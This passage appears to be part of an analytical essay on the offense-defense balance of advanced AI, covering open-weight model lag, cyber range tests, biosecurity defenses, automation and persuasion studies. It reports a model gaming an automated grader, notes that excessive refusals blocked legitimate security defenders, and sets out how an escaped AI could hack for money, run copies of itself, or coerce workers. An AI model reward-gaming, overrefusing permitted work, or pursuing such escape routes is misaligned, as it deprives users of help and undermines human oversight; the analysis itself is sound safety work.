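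In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only computer security. It put the lag between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests.

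Later estimates fall in a similar range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These numbers give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which may be much less than the time it will take to match today's best. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index in June, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model had already reached 60. Epoch AI compares its own 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When the measured lag is four months, closing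 the gap can therefore take twice as long.

AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested the newer open-weight Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

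Lower prices partly offset the lag. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. Someone could therefore run about 45 copies of V4-Pro for the price of one copy of Opus 4.5, which would help with work that can be divided among them.

Lags might also show whether AI has begun to speed up the leaders' own AI research, since followers should then be falling further behind. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap widened slightly, but AISI's narrowed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, may grow to nine months. It attributes this to American restrictions on renting out advanced chips and to stronger measures against distillation (training a model on a rival's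 output). Neither cause involves AI speeding up AI research, so even a nine-month gap would be poor evidence of such a speedup.

Progress can accelerate while the lag stays constant. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the gap produced by a four-month lag grows from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.

The leading companies are much closer to each other than to open-weight developers. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used index at its most expensive setting, but that at a more reasonable setting "everyone is tied at 62". Companies may have better systems that they have not released, so the true gaps could be larger. Still, there is little public evidence that anyone has a six-month lead.

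A model that is level with its rivals is not necessarily safe, though. Mowshowitz called one of the other leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "pretty misaligned", meaning that it often pursued what an automated grader would reward instead of what the user wanted. That is much less serious than seeking power, but it shows that a developer can reach the frontier without solving even this milder problem.

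Control of computing power is more concentrated than knowledge of how to build models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. If those companies are among the restrained actors, they could run far more copies of a defensive system than most attackers could run of their own system. Their advantage in training is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 nearly equaled GPT-5's score less than six months later with about a tenth of the computing power, though it considers its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

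### When the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how leading developers can stay ahead even as imitating them gets cheaper. As hardware and methods improve, more people can afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and the same money buys a better model (the *performance effect*). The biggest spenders also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

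The cost of training a model to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. If the cost of some dangerous ability fell at the same rate from an initial $1 billion, a group with $10 million could afford it after three and a half years. Pilz and colleagues call the time between an ability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the critical period. Toner's adaptation buffer is similar but starts earlier, with a good forecast.

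Publishing or stealing a model's parameters can end this period immediately. A group with $10 million doesn't have to wait three and a half years for training to get cheaper if it can use a model that a richer developer has already trained. The measured lag of a few months therefore reflects both how soon well-funded developers publish their models and how fast training costs fall.

During the critical period, the leading developers could use their better models for defense, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The time needed to fix those flaws is a separate problem. Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders may not build such defenses unless governments pay for them, and that some defenses need legal permission to operate inside private networks or read private messages.

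A better model may not help defenders where attack is much easier than defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI that is very good at predicting protein structures but can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The lead may also shrink if performance approaches a ceiling, since smaller developers keep improving while the leaders have little room to improve, though the leaders could still run more copies.

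Some dangerous abilities might not appear in the most expensive models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A specialized biological tool could therefore come from a fairly small group, and the biggest developers would have no chance to examine it early.

Pilz and colleagues recognize that misaligned models would weaken their case further, since the leaders couldn't rely on them for defense and might lose some of their lead by putting safety first. Even if every leader refused to deploy an uncontrollable model, falling costs would eventually let somebody else build one. The leaders' restraint would then have delayed such a model, and the value of the delay would depend on how people used the time.

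All of this assumes that the reckless developer is behind. If it is level with the leaders, as several companies were with each other in late 2026, the others discover a dangerous ability at about the same time as it does. They then have almost no critical period and would have to rely on their greater combined resources. If the reckless developer is ahead, it has the critical period to itself, and the others may not learn of the new ability until it is used.

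However, a developer at the frontier is easier to watch because it needs a very large computing cluster. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require the owners of such clusters to test their models, monitor large deployments and step in quickly when a model causes harm. A government could apply these rules to a reckless company long before its system was loose.

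## Attack and defense in computer security

An escaped AI system would start with very few resources, and hacking is one way it could get more. It could steal money, take over computers to run more copies of itself, or break into power grids and factories. It could also switch off the defenders' systems.

AI tools that help attackers find flaws in software can also help developers find and fix them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives such tools as an example of defensive technology that may also help attackers, and treats how to steer the balance toward safety as an open question.

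Hacking alone would probably not cause a catastrophe. Emptying the world's banks would be a disaster, but people would still be alive and in charge. Hacking matters more as a step toward controlling weapons, laboratories or enough hardware to compete with everyone else. It is also relevant to Buterin's second condition for a successful defense, which is that the attacker cannot disable every country's protections at once.

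### How the balance changes with effort

The earlier examples treated the offense-defense balance as fixed. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how it changes when the attacker and the defender both invest more. They expect extra investment to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest illustration is a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful. They apply this to the Maginot Line, Yudkowsky's example of a mistake that France had no chance to correct. Cost seems to have been a significant reason France did not extend the line, so they find it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

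Attackers can break into software through its flaws. A *zero day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws. Eric Rescorla, whose work Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, concluded that defenders therefore gain little by searching, since they mostly fix flaws that attackers haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when effort is low. But the number of flaws is finite, so a defender who has found nearly all of them leaves the attacker with very few.

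A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a set of programs contains 1,000 flaws. The attacker finds a share *a* of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes a share *d*. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found the flaw and the defender has not fixed it, so

usable flaws = 1000 × a × (1 − d)

| Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
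| 10% | 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 95% | 95% | About 48 |
| 95% | 50% | 475 |
| 50% | 95% | 25 |

If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the danger rises until each finds half the flaws, then falls. The danger also depends heavily on who gets better tools first. In the last two rows, the attacker has 475 usable flaws when it finds 95% and the defender finds 50%, but only 25 when those rates are swapped.

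The nineteen developers' larger resources help less here than one might expect. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, each unit of effort finds one, and the nineteen always put in 19 times as much effort as the twentieth. When the nineteen have fixed half the flaws, the twentieth has found about 26 and can still use about 13 of them. It still has more than one usable flaw until the nineteen have fixed about 98%.

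The example assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favor the defender. If both sides use the same tool and it leads them to the same 500 flaws, the attacker has none left to exploit once the defender has fixed them. The twentieth developer would be more dangerous with a system that finds different flaws. This is another reason for the nineteen to use several companies' AI systems instead of many copies of one.

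### What the example leaves out

After defenders find a flaw, somebody has to write a repair, and the people who use the software have to install it. If defenders find 95% of the flaws, write repairs for 90% of those, and get 60% of the repairs installed, they fix only about 51% of all the flaws. If there are 1,000 flaws, an attacker who also finds 95% would have about 460 left to use, compared with 48 if every flaw the defenders found had been fixed.

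Some systems are never repaired, because they are too old or nobody maintains them. Even an excellent AI system for finding flaws does not help a hospital that fixes none of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that both attackers and defenders invest, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organizations with outdated security, stresses that defenders may not. If a defender invests nothing, the attacker gains from any effort.

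Developers also keep writing new code, which contains new flaws. If a company's software gains one new flaw a day and each stays open for thirty days, about thirty are open at any time. If the company fixes each within six hours, usually none are open. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to have a decisive advantage in the long run only if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

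People make mistakes even when the software is sound. They choose weak passwords, give colleagues unnecessary access, and believe fraudulent emails. No software patch can stop employees from trusting a convincing message. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that trick people for future work, and there is no obvious reason that these attacks should follow the same curve.

A count of usable flaws can also be misleading because one may be enough for an intrusion. Suppose a critical system has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an intruder in. If the attacker finds 95% of them and the defender fixes 95%, each flaw has a 4.75% chance of being usable, and there is about a 62% chance that at least one is. That risk is lower than if both rates were 50%, when an intrusion would be almost certain, but few people would accept it for a nuclear arsenal.

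Defenders can improve the odds by making an intruder get past several barriers. If there are four and each stops 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If AI then let attackers try a thousand times as often, three more barriers of the same quality would cancel that out, because each one cuts successful attempts by a factor of ten. This arithmetic holds only if the barriers fail independently, and one stolen administrator's account might open several of them.

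### Buterin's endgame and the time before it

Vitalik Buterin expects the "endgame" of computer security to strongly favor defenders. He disagrees with the many people in the field who think the best anyone can do is patch flaws quickly as they are discovered.

Companies now release software and then spend years finding its flaws. Buterin thinks that if good AI tools for finding flaws are openly available, developers will run them before releasing anything. They could also use *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. An attacker who ran equally good tools after the release would find nothing. Buterin adds that software makers are getting better at isolating programs, so that a flaw in one does not expose everything else on the computer.

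He expects two kinds of flaw to survive. The first arises because human intentions are complicated, so a specification can be wrong even when the program matches it perfectly. The second will remain in software where security is unimportant, because companies will use their productivity gains to write more code instead of safer code. He thinks neither kind is relevant to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive". He seems to dismiss the first kind too quickly, because deciding who may shut down a power station, and under what circumstances, is also complicated.

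Buterin's evidence for the trend is thin. It is a line drawn through the results of a survey that he had an AI tool compile, showing bugs per thousand lines of code when developers use top-quality security techniques. Most developers do not use them. The total number of bugs can also rise while bugs per line fall. If bugs per line halve and the amount of code triples, there are 50% more bugs.

Buterin has a better argument, which starts from his opponents' own assumptions. The *AI 2027* scenario gives its leading AI 100 million superintelligent copies that think thousands of times faster than people. Buterin says that if so many copies could not write code without exploitable flaws, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario supposes. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the attacker has superintelligence while the defenders have only today's software.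 It is weaker if the defenders cannot trust their own best AI systems, which could leave backdoors for their own use.

Computers also need secure hardware, and Buterin thinks this will require manufacturers to build checks into the production of critical components. A developer can send out new software in an afternoon, but a country might take years to replace the chips in its power grid.

Buterin acknowledges that an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug finder would find lots of bugs in the short term. He and the pessimists may therefore both be right, but about different periods. An unrestricted system that appears after defenders have repaired the world's software may find little to exploit. One that appears while half of that software is still unrepaired could find a great deal, and if it caused a catastrophe then, the later security would come too late. Lohn argues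 that whichever side has the advantage, the practical goal is to shift the balance further toward defense.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI has tested how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It uses short tasks that each involve one skill, and *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete a whole attack.

One test range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. AISI estimates that an attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary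 office computers there, not the industrial equipment.

The networks in these tests had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would need for each short cyber task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. After a year, models would manage tasks nearly three times as long at the first rate and nearly six times as long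 at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The measurements have become less informative as the models have improved. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task to compare models fairly over time. Without this limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a trend.

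About a month after AISI's first results, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI points out that capability can jump without a new model release. The nineteen developers could therefore face a rival whose system became considerably more dangerous without any announcement.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network with no planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated computer for administrators,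 protected internal traffic, and automated protection software. The models had to gain administrative control of the research area.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range the first time AISI tried, although AISI had spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

| Model | Range | Successes | Reported |
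|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

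Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

Zero Energy was better protected than the earlier ranges, but still had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Help Net Security lists other limits. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest patches. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

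AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so its results may overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. But disabling them was the right way to estimate what the twentieth developer's system could do, because an unrestricted system would have no such safeguards.

A mistake in setting up the network made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review had missed the error. The models might have done worse without this help, and AISI plans to correct it and also run a test that starts outside the network. But specialists had designed and checked this network, and companies that have never had such a review probably make more mistakes.

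AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might improve a model's performance. The test may therefore understate what the models could do against a company without an alert security team, though it may overstate what they could do against a company that has one.

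Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, takes a similar view. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes his warning that the results do not prove AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

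Haigh also thinks defenders could detect these attacks, though Diario TI notes that detection is useful only if they react in time. A security team would have a good chance of interrupting a 15-hour attack if it responded to an alarm within an hour, but not if it read the alarm after the weekend. Faster models will shorten the time available. The typical run took nearly 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra and about 15 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

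The low price helps both attackers and defenders. At $168 each, a thousand attacks of this kind would cost $168,000. A criminal group could afford that, and an AI system with some stolen money might be able to. A company could pay the same $168 to learn how an intruder would get into its network, but it would then have to pay to fix the weaknesses.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers with a powerful hacking model can let defenders use it before anyone else. In the example with 1,000 flaws, this is an attempt to raise *d* before *a* catches up. This form of restraint adds to defense, unlike keeping the model switched off.

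Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release and launched it together with a security program called Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). In May, OpenAI gave only security professionals access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In August, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

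A single company cannot decide how long such a head start lasts. Soon after AISI tested Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest short tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder describes the difference as within the margin of error. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, defenders would have gained only a few weeks from Anthropic's caution. Open-weight models also limit the head start. Haigh assumes they lag by four to six months and expects them to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027.

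Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders get the model first and fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month. The attacker then gets an equally good model and immediately finds 95% of all 1,000 flaws.

| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | Usable flaws after a 4-month head start | After a 6-month head start |
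|---|---|---|
| 20% | 389 | 249 |
| 50% | 59 | 15 |

Two more months of head start help defenders, but fixing flaws faster helps them much more. If they fix only 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they would need a head start of over thirteen months to fix 95% of the total.

AISI writes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. It gives no figures for repairs, which matter more for judging the defenders' head start. A program that found ten thousand flaws and led to a thousand repairs would have achieved less than one that found two thousand and repaired them all. The time taken to install each repair also matters, because publishing a repair reveals the flaw's existence to attackers.

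The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws in systems exposed to the internet within hours instead of days, disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor, and practice recovering from an attack. Haigh says that none of this is new and that the necessary tools already exist, but that using them has become urgent. This gives some support to both sides, because defenders do not have to wait for an invention, but many organizations have known what to do for years and still have not done it.

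The organizations least able to make repairs are also unlikely to be the first to get a restricted model. A large software company can assign a team to repairs immediately, while a small water company has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products and then find someone to install the updates. An unrestricted system that needs only a foothold and some stolen computing power can attack the water company first.

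### When safeguards get in defenders' way

A model that refuses to help attackers may also refuse to help defenders, because a request to find a flaw can look the same from either. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that restrictions might have this effect.

By the following year, many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models, Axios reported. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted, and expanded Daybreak, the program that gives defenders its security tools. The refusals were evidently common enough for OpenAI to build a product to address them, but that doesn't show how many repairs they delayed or whether any intrusion succeeded because of a refusal.

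In the example with 1,000 flaws, the attacker and the defender each find 95% without safeguards, which leaves about 48 usable flaws. Suppose safeguards cut the attacker's share to 10% but also cut the defender's to 50%. That leaves 50 usable flaws, almost the same number. If the defender still finds 50% but the attacker's share falls only to 50%, 250 usable flaws remain, about five times as many as without safeguards.

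Vetting is supposed to solve this by restricting attackers without restricting defenders. OpenAI also uses it for GPT-6.2 Astra. Responding to AISI's test, the company said that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk requests and that users need an additional security review for broader access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If vetting works perfectly, the attacker stays at 10% and the defender reaches 95%, which leaves 5 usable flaws. In practice, some attackers will pass the review, and some defenders, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, may never apply.

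Safeguards are much less useful once somebody has deployed an unrestricted system. Attackers using the twentieth developer's system can find 95% of flaws, whatever the other nineteen companies' models refuse to do. If those refusals keep defenders at 50%, attackers have 475 usable flaws, compared with 48 if defenders also reach 95%. The nineteen companies would therefore need a way to quickly give defenders fuller access in an emergency, including the many organizations they had not already vetted.

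## Attack and defense in biology, physical force and persuasion

If Buterin is right and defenders eventually make the world's important software secure, an unrestricted system could no longer steal money or take over other people's computers. It might still use a disease, machines that can injure people, or persuasion.

Good computer security would make all of these harder. If a system can't break into a laboratory's equipment or seize an army's drones, it has to buy its own or find people willing to help. But computer security can't stop a disease from spreading between people or a soldier from changing sides.

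### Clean air and quick tests

A small attack with a disease can become a huge one because the disease spreads by itself. How fast it spreads depends on its *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, it is around 15.

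In his response to *AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin estimates how much three defenses could slow an airborne disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so they can quarantine, would cut it by a factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the lungs and airways would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, the three would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), reducing a reproduction number of 15 to about 0.8.

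He gives the overall reduction as "perhaps 10-20x", which may or may not be enough to stop a disease like measles. If the true factor is 10, the reproduction number of measles falls only to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing.

The estimate also assumes that the defenses work everywhere. If all three cover only half of transmission, then of the 15 people each patient would have infected, 7.5 still catch the disease in unprotected places. The defenses cut the other 7.5 to about 0.4, so the reproduction number is about 7.9. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of coverage and for a less contagious disease.

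| Share of transmission covered | Reproduction number, starting from 15 | Starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The defenses would have to cover almost 99% of transmission to stop the more contagious disease, but only about 71% to stop the less contagious one. A country that put filters in every school, office and train but not in homes might stop the less contagious disease, but would almost certainly fail to stop the other.

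Even full coverage wouldn't protect the people an attacker infects directly. With a reproduction number of 15/18, each of those first infections leads to an average of six in total, including itself. An attacker who infected 10,000 people would cause about 60,000 infections, a disaster but far short of a catastrophe. The harm would depend on how many people the attacker could infect directly, because the disease could no longer sustain its own spread.

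In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin imagines a plague with a reproduction number of 18, a long incubation period and a 45% death rate. He says that today it would be in every major city before anyone thought about how to respond. If everybody caught it, more than three and a half billion people would die and over four billion would survive. To kill nearly everyone, an attacker would need something deadlier, several diseases at once, or a way to kill the survivors.

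Buterin thinks that testing wastewater and watching social media for clusters of illness might have revealed Covid-19 a month sooner. He complains that almost nobody is building these defenses, although they require no authoritarian measures and at most $5 billion of government money. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that defenses will be ready on time, because governments had just lived through a pandemic and could easily have spent that much.

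### Who has the advantage now

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that one study suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase that advantage. The study is *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by RAND's Casey Aveggio and three colleagues. One study is limited evidence, but it fits Buterin's account of what would happen today. His optimism depends on the filters and sensors being installed.

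Part of the problem is AI tools that specialize in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best ones as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both risky and available to anyone. Another survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Even if nineteen AI companies restrict their chatbots, people can still use the biology tools they have already downloaded.

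Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a proposal for tiered access that would let only legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the greater concern is what universities and research institutes publish. Restricting that data could slow medical research, including work on the vaccines and treatments that defenders need.

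Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also screen their orders and customers, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well such resilience measures work against threats involving AI. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection and crisis response and to enable more sophisticated weapons. They don't say which effect is larger, and they propose a research agenda.

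### AI help for laboratory beginners

AI models do very well on tests of biological knowledge. Bengio and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, so a model that scores well may not be much practical help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. The researchers randomly chose 77 to have the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no instructions for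 the tasks and could try as often as they liked.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes in total, though, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

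AI seems to have helped these beginners modestly, if at all. The models often made mistakes on the task that required the most specialized design work, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. But the models date from mid-2025, and later ones may make fewer mistakes.

The trial is also better evidence about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could, than about an unrestricted system acting for itself. It suggests that in 2025 a chatbot would not have made many of those people competent. A system acting for itself would have no reason to rely on an undergraduate working alone. It could hire trained people who didn't know what they were working on, or use automated laboratories.

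Developers have been more cautious than this result alone would justify. Bengio and colleagues describe three examples from 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having high biological capability as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning. All three were saying only that they could not show their models were safe, not that the models were dangerous. A developer without restraint could skip both the tests and the safeguards.

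### Power stations, factories and robots

AI systems still depend on human workers for electricity and spare parts, so one that killed nearly everyone today would destroy itself. This is one of the strongest reasons to doubt that an unrestricted system could cause human extinction soon.

Automation will weaken this protection, though perhaps not gradually. Suppose it takes 200 kinds of work to keep a data center running indefinitely, from mining copper to repairing transformers, and robots can do 198 of them. The system still has its own weakest-link problem, because it needs people for the other two and lacking either skill is enough to stop everything. The share of automated work could rise from 50% to 99% without making an attack much safer for the system, and automating the last 1% could then remove the protection completely.

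Existing equipment could also keep an AI system running while it learned the skills it lacked. If a tenth of its remaining computers failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have 59% after five years. It would only have to learn those skills before the rest wore out and keep the electricity on in the meantime.

An AI system could also need people without needing them to be free. Dictators depend on farmers and soldiers without giving them any say, and an AI system could pay, trick or threaten the workers it needed. Its dependence on people protects their lives much better than it protects their power, and permanently losing that power would also be a catastrophe.

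Whether automation helps the defenders depends on who controls the robots. If the nineteen developers and their governments own most of them and keep their software secure, more automation gives the defenders a larger force. The twentieth developer's system would then have to build its own factories, which are hard to hide. But if one supplier's software runs most of the world's robots, whoever controls that software may not need to build any robots or factories.

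Fighting machines don't always give the richer side an advantage. In the Wiblin interview, Buterin says that Ukraine, which has almost no navy, cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine was defending itself, but an attacker with few resources could use the same approach. Buterin is wary of developing weapons in the name of defense because nobody knows who will be using them in five years.

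He prefers technologies that help people survive. He says most deaths in a nuclear war would come from the collapse of supply chains, and that villages that produced their own electricity and food could avoid many of them. The same preparations would help against an AI system that attacked the power grid, and would make it safer for governments to shut down infrastructure in an emergency.

Buterin's defenses against disease would not stop the mosquito-sized killer drones in *AI 2027*. He thinks such drones couldn't produce a sudden, clean victory, and that it is clearer how to defend against them with similar technology. He gives little detail, and matching an attacker's drones requires factories that can produce about as many.

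### Winning people over

An unrestricted system might not need force if people will do what it asks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human arguing for it, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points.

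Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The human debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and limited its messages to human length. Normally it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were bad at noticing which claims were false.

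AI was also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. After a chat about the charity Save the Children, people could donate some of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months.

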